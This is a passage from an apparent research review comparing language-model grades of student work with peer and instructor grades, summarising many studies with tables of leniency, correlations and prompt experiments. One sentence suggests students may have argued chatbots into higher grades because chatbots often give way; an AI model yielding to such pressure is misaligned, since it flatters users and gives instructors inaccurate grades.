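GPT-4's advantage over the peers is unlikely to be due to chance, at least for this instructor and these courses. With the instructor's rubric, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the peers' by 6.7 percent of the available points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 9. There is also good evidence that GPT-4's grades were closer to the instructor's than GPT-3.5's were with the same rubric.

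The data give much weaker support to the claim that a rubric makes GPT-4 more accurate. Adding the instructor's rubric reduced GPT-4's error on five of the 12 questions and increased it on the other seven. The Friedman test supports the narrower claim that a rubric makes GPT-4 less generous.

If the errors in the faulty bootstrapped table do come from shuffled grades, they show how far off each grader would have been having assigned the same grades to the answers at random. Comparing them with the real errors works like quadratic weighted kappa, but without the squaring. The next table gives average errors in points, with GPT-4 using the instructor's rubric.

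| Course | Peers, real | Peers, shuffled | Reduction | GPT-4, real | GPT-4, shuffled | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 1.41 | 2.24 | 37% | 0.86 | 2.28 | 62% |
| Astrobiology | 1.50 | 3.02 | 50% | 1.20 | 3.05 | 61% |
| History and philosophy | 1.18 | 1.21 | 3% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 10% |

In astronomy and astrobiology, GPT-4's grades reflected which answers the instructor preferred, and did so more accurately than peer grades, most clearly in astronomy. In history and philosophy, both sets of grades did this only slightly better than chance, so GPT-4's advantage there came mainly from grading less generously than the peers.

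## What do other studies that compare ChatGPT, peers and instructors find?

Other studies differ on whether a language model's grades or peer grades are closer to the instructor's. Peer grades were closer in a course in Israel, while ChatGPT's were closer in a course in Palestine. Counting the results on each side would not be very informative, because the studies differ so much in what information the model had, who operated it and what the students wrote. GPT-4's advantage in the astronomy-course experiment may therefore depend on the conditions there.

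### Group projects in a course on measurement

Usher and Faraon, in *Who grades best?*, a 2025 journal article, compared ChatGPT, peers and the course instructor on group projects by 184 undergraduates. Detailed figures appear in a 2026 conference paper, Usher and Faraon's *Who Is the Most Accurate Evaluator?*

The students were taking a compulsory course on measurement and evaluation in 2023–24 or 2024–25. In groups of three or four, they designed an online questionnaire on a topic of their choice. The rubric divided the grade into six parts: the research aim, the population, the research questions, the closed questions, the open questions and the questionnaire's introduction. Each student graded two classmates' projects anonymously, then had ChatGPT grade a project with the same rubric. The instructor supplied the prompts, but the students ran ChatGPT themselves and could continue the conversation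 if they saw a need. The conference paper doesn't name a model version.

ChatGPT's grades averaged 91.46 out of 100, the peers' 85.56 and the instructor's 83.13. Usher and Faraon also split the projects into three levels by the instructor's grade.

| Instructor's grade | Students | ChatGPT bias | Peer bias | ChatGPT correlation | Peer correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or less | 64 | +14.20 | +6.38 | −0.06 | 0.51 |
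| 81 to 86 | 65 | +7.53 | +2.81 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 87 or more | 55 | +2.45 | −2.61 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| All | 184 | +8.33 | +2.43 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The published averages, standard deviations and correlations imply a root-mean-square error of about 11 points for ChatGPT and 7 for the peers. Much of that difference arises because ChatGPT's grades were higher on average than the instructor's. Without the average bias, the errors would be 7.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.4 for the peers. But giving every project the instructor's average grade of 83 would also produce an error of 6.4 points, so the peers' grades were not very informative either.

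Usher and Faraon conclude that ChatGPT aligns better with the instructor as projects improve. Its bias shrinks, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT is better at judging good work. If the instructor's grades roughly follow a normal distribution, they averaged about 76 for the weakest group of projects and 90.5 for the strongest. Adding ChatGPT's bias for each group gives it averages of about 90.5 and 93. The instructor's average was about 14 points higher for the strongest group and ChatGPT's only 2.5 points higher, so the gap narrowed mainly because the instructor's grades rose towards ChatGPT's. The peers' average was about 5 points higher for the strongest group, which is also a smaller difference than the instructor's but a larger one than ChatGPT's.

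The correlations with the instructor's grades are better evidence on this point. For the strongest projects, the correlation was 0.40 for ChatGPT and 0.30 for peers, but the 55 students in that group had perhaps 14 to 18 projects between them, too few to distinguish those two figures. The difference was much larger for weak projects, where peer grades partly matched the instructor's ranking and ChatGPT's grades apparently did not match it at all.

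The same problem affects the whole sample, because the analysis treats 184 students as separate cases, but groups of three or four can have produced only 46 to 61 projects. ChatGPT's leniency is far too large to be due to sampling chance. The difference between the overall correlations is less certain, and it would not be statistically significant with 50 independent projects.

Usher's *AI Chatbots vs. Human Assessors*, an earlier study of the same course, found similar results. It covered 76 students from 2023–24, who could choose a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The chatbots' grades averaged 92.04, the instructor's 84.24 and the peers' 83.47. The correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.42 for the chatbots and 0.63 for the peers. The later study covers the same academic year, so the two samples may overlap and shouldn't count as independent replications.

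### A contrary result and an undecided one

Taqatqa, Hakawati and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Consistency of AI, Peer, Self, and Expert Assessments*, found instead that ChatGPT's assessments correlated more strongly with expert assessments than peer assessments did. At An-Najah National University in Palestine, experts, peers, the students themselves and ChatGPT assessed graduation projects from the Faculty of Education, using a rubric based on standards set by specialists. The correlation with the experts' assessments was 0.897 for ChatGPT, 0.484 for self-assessment and 0.380 for peers.

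A correlation of 0.897 is unusually high for this kind of work. By the ceiling formula, a correlation that high requires the experts' own grades to have a reliability of at least 0.80 (0.897²), unless ChatGPT shared some of their errors. Experts can reach that level, especially if several of them grade each project, but many pairs of university markers don't. The correlation doesn't show whether ChatGPT graded as generously as it did in Israel.

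Taqatqa and colleagues also cite *Automated versus Peer Assessment* (2024), a study of English public speaking. They report that it found automated assessment more accurate than peer assessment but still in need of refinement for complex educational settings.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence, Peer, and Instructor Feedback Across Scientific Communication Assignments* (Boies, 2026) covers a newer model, ChatGPT-5, in three biology courses that Boies taught at St. Mary's University in Texas in autumn 2025. Boies, two untrained classmates and ChatGPT-5 independently scored each student's first draft. The drafts were 38 infographics on nutrition, 15 infographics on bioinformatics and 23 articles on the ethics of genomics.

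The intraclass correlation among ChatGPT-5, peers and the instructor was 0.79 for nutrition, 0.54 for bioinformatics and 0.80 for genomics. These figures describe the average of all three sources. The equivalents for a single source are 0.56, 0.28 and 0.57, or 0.49, 0.37 and 0.56 when only ChatGPT-5 and the instructor are compared. Boies doesn't report the agreement between peers and the instructor, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT-5 or peers came closer to the instructor's grades.

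The published figures do allow a partial answer. If the three sources spread their scores about equally, the three-way coefficient is roughly the average of the three pairs. In nutrition, the two pairs that include the peers must then average about 0.59, higher than the 0.49 for ChatGPT-5 and the instructor. In bioinformatics, they average only 0.24. Either way, the peers could be agreeing with the instructor, with ChatGPT-5 or with both. (Boies uses a label that usually denotes the consistency version of the coefficient but describes it as absolute agreement, so it isn't clear whether it counts leniency as error.)

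After students revised their work, ChatGPT-5 and the instructor agreed less about the infographics and more about the articles. On the accuracy of the nutrition infographics, the two-source coefficient fell from 0.62 to 0.11. Boies suggests that language models may match instructors better on text than on visual work. But more advanced students wrote the articles, which were also graded with a different rubric, so the difference may not be due to the medium.

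### What changes when peers are the standard?

*Comparison of Generative AI and Peer Assessment in Essay Evaluation* (Tamura, 2025) compares AI scores with peer scores, without instructor grades. At Sophia University in Japan, 117 undergraduates each wrote a two-page research plan, and five classmates scored each plan with a nine-item rubric. Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4o, ChatGPT o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the same plans with the same rubric. For every model except ChatGPT 4o, the correlation with the peer scores was between 0.677 and 0.698.

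Tamura wanted a correlation of at least 0.8 and concludes that the rubric needs work. The peers' inconsistency may contribute just as much to the shortfall. If they were only as reliable as the five peers per map in the mapping course, even a perfect judge of quality would reach a correlation of just 0.80 with their average. The models could then be close to the best possible result, and adding more peers might raise the correlation as much as rewriting the rubric.

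Tamura also told the models to grade strictly. This hardly changed the correlations, but lowering every grade by the same amount would not have changed them.

With peers as the standard, any mistake that most of them share counts as correct. A model that matched a strict instructor perfectly would look too harsh beside lenient classmates, and one that copied their leniency would look accurate. Nor does close agreement with peers imply close agreement with an instructor. If a model's correlation with peers is a and the peers' correlation with the instructor is b, the model's correlation with the instructor can lie anywhere in the range

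ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

In Tamura's study, a = 0.69. Li, Xiong and colleagues found an average of 0.63 for peers and teachers, which I use for b. These values give a range from −0.13 to almost 1. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but Tamura's data can't narrow the range.

Tamura defends the choice partly as a way to treat assessment as part of learning, and partly by citing studies in which peer and teacher grades had correlations of 0.68 to 0.89. Tamura also lists one of these studies, by Stefani, as evidence against peer grading, because the students gave higher average grades than the staff. Peer grades can be higher on average and still correlate with staff grades, as Grader A shows.

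The five models also agreed with one another more than the five peers did. The variance was 114 among the models' scores and 227 among the peers', or standard deviations of about 11 and 15 points. A student's grade therefore depends less on which model grades the work than on which peer does, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

### Why the results differ

The correlations below are with the instructor's or experts' grades. For the astronomy-course experiment, they are the estimates given earlier, based on published standard deviations, and for Boies they are single-source intraclass correlations.

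| Study | Work graded | Model | Model's correlation | Peers' correlation | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impey and colleagues | 120 short answers | GPT-4 | about 0.76 | about 0.51 | GPT-4 |
| Usher | Group projects, 76 students | ChatGPT, Gemini | 0.42 | 0.63 | Peers |
| Usher and Faraon | Group projects, 184 students | ChatGPT | 0.24 | 0.48 | Peers |
| Taqatqa and colleagues | Graduation projects | ChatGPT | 0.90 | 0.38 | ChatGPT |
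| Boies | 76 infographics and articles | ChatGPT-5 | 0.37 to 0.56 | not reported | Unclear |
| Tamura | 117 research plans | Five models | no instructor | no instructor | Unclear |

The most convincing explanation for the Israeli results is that the peers, unlike ChatGPT, had attended the course. In Arizona, GPT-4 received the instructor's model answer, which contained most of the relevant astronomy. A questionnaire on a freely chosen topic has no model answer, and the rubric can't cover everything the instructor taught. In one of Usher's examples, a chatbot advised a student to add a hypothesis, which the class had not discussed. Others recommended stating the direction of a relationship in the research question, which contradicted the course. A classmate spotted a question that asked two things at once and recalled that the lecturer had warned against it.

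The way students used the chatbots may also have raised the grades. They seem to have submitted their own groups' projects, since one student rejected Gemini's suggestion as irrelevant to the aim "we" had presented. That would give them a reason to argue for higher grades, and chatbots often give way. The Arizona researchers used fixed prompts, and Boies graded each submission in a separate conversation with the memory features off. Neither Israeli paper separates the model's leniency from the effect of the students' conversations with it.

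The correlations are hard to compare across studies because the quality of the work varied more in some than in others. The Arizona group chose answers with a wide range of peer grades, while the instructor's grades for the Israeli projects had a standard deviation of only 6.4 points out of 100. Once the average bias is removed, ChatGPT's errors on the Israeli projects were about 7 points, smaller than GPT-4's 15 to 22 percent in Arizona. The lower correlation in the Israeli study therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT made larger errors. The projects were more alike, which made them harder to rank. Peers faced the same difficulty, so it can't explain why they did better than ChatGPT in one study and worse in another.

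The number of peers matters too. Each Israeli student graded two projects, and each project had three or four authors, so an even distribution would give every project six to eight peer grades, up to twice as many as on Coursera. The conference paper doesn't explain how they were combined. In Boies, only two peers graded each draft. Based on the mapping course's figures, the average of two peers' grades can't be expected to correlate above 0.62 with any instructor's grades.

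Peer scores tracked the teacher's grade more closely than that in *Leveraging Peer, Self, and Teacher Assessments for Generative AI-Enhanced Feedback* (Becerra and Cobos, 2025), a study of oral presentations by 46 final-year engineering students in Madrid. Two random classmates and the teacher scored each presentation with a 15-item rubric, and the teacher separately gave an overall grade. The two peers' average score had a correlation of 0.69 with that grade. Even the teacher's own rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.88 with it. The students had been taught the rubric and could consult it throughout the course, which may have helped. The system used AI to write feedback, not to grade, so the study has no AI scores to compare with the peers' scores.

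None of these studies tests whether trained peers would grade better than a model. *Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* (2026) provides the closest evidence. Students who marked academic work alone were harsher than experts about its rigour and inconsistent about its originality, but with AI support their marks came closer to the experts'. An instructor may therefore be able to combine peers and a model, though a combined grade can't show which of them judges better alone.

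### Has anyone repeated the MOOC experiment?

No published study appears to have repeated the Arizona comparison in a MOOC with more answers or several instructors. Coursera compared AI grades with peer grades on its own platform and found that the AI grades were 3 percent lower on average. The comparison had no instructor grades for the same work, so the difference could mean that the peers graded too leniently or that the AI graded too strictly.

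*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of research proposals from a computer science course in Darmstadt, comes closest to providing a better standard. The course had 12 participating instructors in the first year and 23 in the second. To measure agreement, two instructors independently graded each draft in the first release on 36 criteria. The researchers also had language models score the proposals, so a model can be checked against the disagreement between instructors, which the Arizona data do not allow.

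The first release has only 55 proposals, but the second adds 171. Each student also reviewed two classmates' drafts. These reviews contain comments but no grades, so the collection can't be used to test whether peers' or models' grades are closer to the instructors' grades. If the same students also gave scores on the instructors' criteria, that comparison would be possible, though only in a university course with far fewer students than a typical MOOC.

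## How closely did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 track instructors elsewhere, and which prompts helped?

In other studies, agreement between these models and human graders ranged from none to nearly perfect. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, and agreement was usually higher on standard test collections than on work from real courses. Graded examples helped more consistently than anything else an instructor can add to a prompt, but they didn't always help. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2023 to 2025 and concerns models that newer ones have since replaced. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) reports results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only as baselines beside models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max.

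### Why there is no average figure

Li and colleagues synthesized 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. They recorded a QWK for 38 of them, with values from 0.00 to 0.97. The 0.00 comes from a 2025 study by Kim, who had GPT-4 score essays from a local placement test. Most of the studies reported values above 0.30, but many fell short of the usual 0.70 threshold.

Li and colleagues didn't calculate an average because the studies' figures aren't comparable. Some studies report QWK, and others report a correlation, which ignores leniency. Some tried many prompts and published only the best result, while others gave an average or a range, so a pooled figure would favor studies that tried more prompts. Results also varied widely within single studies. In experiments by Lee and others (2024), QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the essays.

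The synthesis doesn't establish which prompts work, either. Li and colleagues planned to record each study's prompting methods but gave up because the papers often described them unclearly. They noticed higher agreement in studies that used detailed rubrics and example essays, though those studies may have differed in other ways.

Only seven of the 65 studies concern writing for a subject course, and 55 concern language learning. A grader can judge much of a language essay by its grammar, vocabulary and organisation, but grading astronomy answers also requires knowing whether the astronomy is right. But subject matter doesn't always lower agreement. The highest correlation in the synthesis, 0.91, comes from a study of physics essays by secondary-school students.

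### Essays from university courses

In *Grading the Graders*, Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues compared grades from eight instructors with grades from ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4o (which runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4). The instructors and both versions of ChatGPT independently graded 186 essays from an introductory psychology course, using the same detailed rubric. On average, ChatGPT 3.5 graded more generously than the instructors, and ChatGPT 4o came closer to them. But both versions compressed the grades by being lenient with weak essays and strict with strong ones.

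In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, Lundgren (2024) had GPT-4 grade 60 research papers from a master's course in political science at the University of Gothenburg. The papers were about 3,500 words long, and teachers had graded them from 1 to 7. Lundgren tried four prompts. The basic one asked only for a grade. The second added a grading matrix with specific criteria, and the third instead added two reference papers, one of middling and one of high quality. The fourth included all of this and the expected distribution of grades.

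| Grader | Mean | Standard deviation | Exact agreement | Pearson correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 4.95 | 1.47 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 5.60 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, grading criteria | 5.03 | 0.45 | 25% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, reference papers | 5.30 | 0.77 | 27% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, everything | 5.17 | 0.81 | 27% | 0.26 | 0.13 |

(The 0.43 is doubtful. The Spearman correlation for the same grades is only 0.10, so either a few extreme grades or a misprint may be responsible.)

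With the basic prompt, GPT-4 was lenient by 0.65 points. Adding the grading criteria removed nearly all of that leniency, but the correlation barely changed and exact agreement fell. Similarly, in the astronomy-course experiment, a rubric made GPT-4 less generous without clearly making it better at telling stronger answers from weaker ones. The published figures imply a root-mean-square error of about 1.4 to 1.6 points, depending on the prompt. Giving every paper the teachers' average grade would have produced an error of 1.47.

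It is reasonable for GPT-4's grades to vary somewhat less than the teachers', because the teachers' errors add to the spread of their grades. If the teachers' reliability were 0.7, as in the earlier example, a perfect judge's grades would have 84 percent of the teachers' standard deviation. GPT-4's grades had between 31 and 55 percent. Even 55 percent would match a perfect judge only if the teachers' reliability were about 0.30 (0.55²). It could have been that low, since Laming found examiners who agreed that little, and Lundgren had no second set of human grades to check the teachers' reliability. But it seems more likely that most of the difference arose because GPT-4 compressed its grades.

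Lundgren concludes that GPT-4 mainly graded general qualities such as language and made little use of the criteria. The experiment didn't test this directly, and a model that applied the criteria but avoided high and low grades could have produced similar results. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, 2024) offers some support for Lundgren's view. It compared GPT models with 37 teachers who rated German student essays on ten criteria, and the models did particularly well on language-related criteria. They also tended to score too high and needed improvement in judging content.

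GPT-4 did even worse in Milan. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 and human scores on 67 project proposals from a master's course in psychology. The proposals, written in Italian, were 2,500 to 3,000 words long and described new ways to promote mental well-being. GPT-4's scores averaged 27.72 out of 30, 1.38 points above the human raters' average of 26.34. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.03 and its QWK was 0.01. Its root-mean-square error was 2.73 points, while giving every proposal the human average would have produced an error of about 2.2.

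GPT-4 gave all 67 proposals full marks for relevance to the theme of well-being. On that criterion it behaved like Grader B, and its correlation with the human raters is undefined. The other four models in the study, which included Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5, did no better overall, with QWKs between −0.04 and 0.02. The low agreement may be partly due to the human scores, which were bunched near the top of the scale. Two raters assessed each proposal, but the researchers didn't record who gave which score, so they couldn't measure how closely the raters agreed. If the raters hardly agreed with each other, no model could have agreed closely with them.

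*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) covered many more subjects but graded no student work. It tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could pass courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and used GPT-4 to grade the models' open answers. To check those grades, 28 graders from the teaching staff of 11 courses marked 933 of the answers as correct, almost correct, mostly incorrect or wrong. GPT-4 had the official solution and instructions to be strict.

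GPT-4 and the human graders chose the same level for 34 to 45 percent of the answers on average, depending on the model and prompt used to write them. In individual courses, agreement ranged from 19 to 71 percent. Picking at random from the four levels would give 25 percent agreement. GPT-4's grades were only 2.75 points out of 100 higher than the humans' on average, but it made large errors in both directions. On one set of software engineering answers, GPT-4's average grade was 85.9 and the humans' was 62.2. On another set, from a course on the mathematics of data, GPT-4's average was 68.9 and the humans' was 94.5. GPT-4 also used the two middle levels far more often than the humans did and rarely called an answer wrong.

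Machine-written answers may be harder to grade than students' answers. The human graders said some of the machine-written answers were long and full of relevant material but never solved the problem. GPT-4 might give such an answer partial credit where a teacher would give none, much as it gave the rambling astrobiology answer in Arizona too high a grade.

Most of these studies found some leniency, but *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found ChatGPT harsher than human raters on the ASAP school essays. ChatGPT's scores also correlated poorly with the raters' scores. An instructor therefore can't assume that subtracting a point or two from a model's grades will correct them.

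### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

Lundgren, Gaggioli and colleagues, and Borges and colleagues used only GPT-4 among OpenAI's models as a grader, so their results can't show whether it improved on GPT-3.5. Direct comparisons mostly favour GPT-4. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), which used short answers from school pupils, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 greatly raised agreement, while adding graded examples raised it slightly. GPT-4 with examples reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, close to the 0.75 for human graders. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, as QWK does, but weights all disagreements equally.

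*Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024) also found a clear gap between the models on longer school essays, with an average QWK of 0.44 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4 when both were given a rubric. GPT-4's QWK differed even more between the two essay tasks. Averaging the published values for separate qualities of the writing gives about 0.40 on one task and 0.73 on the other.

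### What does each part of a prompt give the model?

Training on vast amounts of text gives a model some information about what good writing looks like, but not about what a particular instructor wants, what the course taught, or how good an answer must be to earn a 7 instead of a 6. Each addition to a prompt supplies only some of this missing information.

A rubric supplies the criteria and their weights, but it helps less with the level of the grades because the model still has to interpret words like "thorough". Yoshida (2025) tested a full rubric, a simplified one and none on TOEFL11, a collection of essays from a test of English as a foreign language. Three of the four models scored about as accurately with the simplified rubric as with the full one. The four included GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, but not GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The result may not carry over to subject courses,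 because a model can already have learned a lot about how examiners judge English essays, while the prompt has to include an instructor's specific requirements, such as two wavelength regions in an answer.

In *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4*, Kortemeyer (2023) tested how GPT-4 grades without a reference answer to supply the facts. GPT-4 judged 14,186 short answers to 504 questions as correct or incorrect, first with a reference answer and then without one. The questions came from SciEntsBank, a collection of science questions for pupils in grades 3 to 6, and Beetle, a collection from a tutorial on basic electricity.

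In the table below, precision is the share of the answers GPT-4 marked correct that were correct. Recall is the share of the correct answers that GPT-4 marked correct. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, gives the number of answers GPT-4 marked correct, rightly or wrongly, for every 100 correct answers in the collection.

| Collection | Reference answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Marked correct per 100 |
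|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank | Yes | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 89 |
| SciEntsBank | No | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 110 |
| Beetle | Yes | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 87 |
| Beetle | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 127 |

The reference answer barely improved F1 on the first collection and lowered it on the second, but on both it moved GPT-4 from too lenient to too strict. GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, perhaps because their wording differed from the reference. The instructions may have contributed, since they required an answer to be a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference when one was provided, but only correct and comprehensive otherwise.

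GPT-4's training probably covered most of the science in these questions, which limits what a reference answer could add. A reference answer should matter more in a course with its own definitions or for a question about assigned readings. Kortemeyer also found that GPT-4 performed about as well as older systems with hand-built features, but worse than language models that researchers had trained specifically on graded answers.

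Graded examples show the model how a particular grader uses the scale, which neither a rubric nor a model answer does well. *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (Yancey, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short essays by English learners, using a European scale of language ability. With calibration examples in the prompt, GPT-4 came close to the performance of modern automated scoring systems. But its agreement with human raters varied with the writer's first language, so good overall agreement could hide poor grading for some groups of students.

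Examples helped much less in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), a study of testing programmes. GPT-4 scored 1,581 responses from the TOEFL, GRE and Praxis tests using the question and rubric but no examples. Later experiments with examples produced no large improvement. Lundgren's two reference papers didn't clearly help either, but they came from the middle and top of the scale, so GPT-4 had no example of a weak paper.

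Adding a graded example to the prompt can even make scoring worse. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* used Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the eight ASAP tasks. One graded example raised the average QWK from 0.517 to 0.540, and several examples gave 0.538, but on the eighth task one example cut QWK from 0.481 to 0.233. The example was always an essay with a medium score, and the model may have stayed too close to it. *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) studies how the examples' grades bias a model's scores, using all 27 possible sequences of grades for three examples graded high, medium or low.

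*The application of GPT-4 in grading design university students' assignment and providing feedback* (Huang, Willems and Poon, 2024) reported a much larger benefit. GPT-4 graded 20 posters by 10 design students in Singapore. The intraclass correlation between its grades and the average of two instructors' grades rose from 0.26 with brief criteria to 0.57 with the full rubric, and to 0.73 when the researchers added one good poster as an example.

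This improvement looks too good. The two instructors, an architect and an engineer, had an intraclass correlation of only 0.17 with each other. By the ceiling formula, even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only about 0.53 with their average. GPT-4's grades may have reflected each instructor's individual tastes, or the result may be partly luck, which is quite possible with 20 posters. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompt and tested it on the same posters, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

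### Changing the grading procedure

Scoring one criterion at a time should stop a model from repeating one overall impression across criteria. *LLM Agents at the Roundtable* (2025) describes a method by Lee and others that turns a rubric into separate criteria, scores the essay on each, then combines the results and rescales them to the range of the human grades. The rescaling alone could improve agreement, because it can correct a model's tendency to grade too high or too close to the middle. In Milan, GPT-4 scored four separate criteria in a single reply and still showed no agreement with the human raters.

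If a model is asked for its reasons before the score, they can influence the score. In a controlled comparison from the Mistral-7B experiments, QWK averaged 0.533 with the explanation before the score, barely above the 0.529 with no explanation, and 0.513 with the explanation after the score. Telling the model to act as an educational researcher made a bigger difference, raising the average from 0.480 to 0.509. These figures are a poor guide to GPT-4, because a small model may not reason well enough to benefit much from explaining first. At EPFL, GPT-4 assessed the accuracy and completeness of each answer before grading it, but the study did not test grading without this step.

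In comparative judgment, the model picks the better of two essays instead of grading each one, and the researchers turn many such choices into scores. In *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*, this raised the average QWK from 0.44 to 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.57 to 0.67 for GPT-4. Nearly all of GPT-4's gain came from the harder of the two essay tasks, where its average rose from about 0.40 to 0.61. On the other task, it rose only from 0.73 to 0.74. Comparison may help most when a model can identify the better essay but can't assign accurate grades. It also takes more work, because 100 essays make 4,950 pairs to compare.

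Researchers can also correct the model's scores afterward. *Exploring the Potential of Using an AI Language Model for Automated Essay Scoring* (Mizumoto and Eguchi, 2023) used text-davinci-003, an early relative of the model behind ChatGPT, to score all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays. QWK was 0.39 for the model alone and just over 0.6 when its scores were combined with measurements of the essays' vocabulary, grammar and cohesion.

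That gain comes from a statistical model that combines the scores with the measurements, not from a better prompt. Someone has to fit that model to essays with known grades, which is how automated scoring worked before language models. Fitting can also correct the level and spread of the scores, so the measurements may not account for the whole gain. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) separates these effects better by fitting corrections with the language models' scores alone, with essay length alone and with both. An instructor could fit a similar correction to a sample of hand-graded answers, but it would take time for each new question.

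### Does the model give the same grade twice?

Gaggioli and colleagues had each model grade every proposal three times with identical instructions, at a temperature of 0.25. If a proposal's grades differed between runs, at least one of them had to be wrong. Kendall's W measures consistency across the runs and is 1 if they rank the proposals identically. For GPT-4's total scores, W was 0.36, only slightly above the average of about 0.33 for three unrelated rankings.

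Kendall's W can come out too low when many scores are tied, as they were here. Another estimate comes from the published errors, which imply that GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point in a single run and 0.69 when averaged over the three runs. The correlation between runs must therefore have been only about 0.2. Even so, most pairs of scores for the same proposal probably differed by no more than 1 point out of 30. GPT-4 gave nearly every proposal a similar high score, and the small differences between proposals were mostly random.

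The average error does not show this, because a grader can make errors of the same average size each time but on different essays. GPT-4's average error was 1.81 points in the first run, 2.09 in the second and 2.03 in the third, and the paper at one point describes the models as highly consistent.

GPT-4 was more repeatable with the design posters, where Huang and colleagues report an intraclass correlation between 0.65 and 0.78 when it graded the same work at different times. Seßler also found that GPT models were more consistent than open models. Human graders are also far from perfectly repeatable, as the Californian readers showed.

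An instructor can reduce random variation by running the model several times and averaging the grades. If the correlation between runs is 0.2, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.43, and the average of ten about 0.71. Averaging doesn't remove errors that recur in every run, such as GPT-4's full marks for relevance. Setting the temperature to zero instead gives the instructor a single grade, without showing how likely a different one was.

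## How closely do models of 2026 track instructors?

Models from early 2026 agreed only moderately with instructors on long university essays and, like GPT-4, kept their grades too close to the middle. One of these models gave grades very close to the instructor's on short exam answers with a detailed marking scheme. The most detailed evidence on essays comes from Corsi and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 undergraduate psychology assignments in March 2026.

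### Psychology assignments from three universities

The assignments came from 125 students at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI grading risks ‘homogenised’ university marking, Cambridge study warns*. The Cambridge work was exam essays of about 1,300 words. The other two universities supplied somewhat longer coursework, including essays, research reports and case studies. Staff had already marked everything for the students' degrees on the British percentage scale, where 70 or more is a First, 60 to 69 an upper second, 50 to 59 a lower second, 40 to 49 a Third and below 40 a fail.

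Corsi and colleagues used a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts and report results for the other 608. Each model marked each assignment once, at a temperature of zero and without graded examples. They also averaged the three models' marks, and these averages had the highest QWK at every university. The table shows the best average for each university.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
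|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| QWK | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| MAE, in points out of 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Same degree class as the instructor | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| RMSE | 7.3 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| RMSE if every assignment got the average mark | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

The last row gives the standard deviation of the instructors' marks, which is the RMSE of a grader who gives everyone the average. The models did much better than that grader only at Cambridge. At Nottingham, Claude and GPT-5.4 did worse, each with an RMSE of 7.6. The models' rankings still correlated positively with the instructors' at all three universities, so the models did pick up some differences in quality.

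The best single model also varied by university. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge (0.61) but the lowest at Manchester Met (0.28), where Claude had the highest (0.33).

MAE was 3.1 points higher at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, mostly because errors were larger on work of the same standard. For assignments that instructors marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge. Manchester Met's marks were also more spread out, which makes large errors more likely for a grader who stays near the middle, but this explains only 0.4 points of the gap. Assignment type doesn't seem to be responsible, since average errors within Manchester Met were similar for essays, reports and case studies. The instructors there may have marked less consistently, but the data can't show this because each assignment has only one final mark.

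The paper's confidence intervals are also too narrow because they are calculated as if the assignments were independent, although each student contributed about six on average.

### Twenty-seven prompts

Before the main test, Corsi and colleagues varied three parts of the prompt, with three options for each.

| Part of the prompt | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None | One line on each degree class, plus the names of the criteria | The university's full rubric |
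| Expected grades | None | The share of earlier assignments in each degree class | The same, plus a warning that models bunch their marks in the middle |
| Procedure | Give a mark | Judge each criterion, then combine the judgments | Choose a degree class, then a mark within it |

This gives 27 prompts (3 × 3 × 3). Each model marked the 153 assignments in the smaller set with every prompt, and the researchers kept the prompt with the lowest RMSE for each model.

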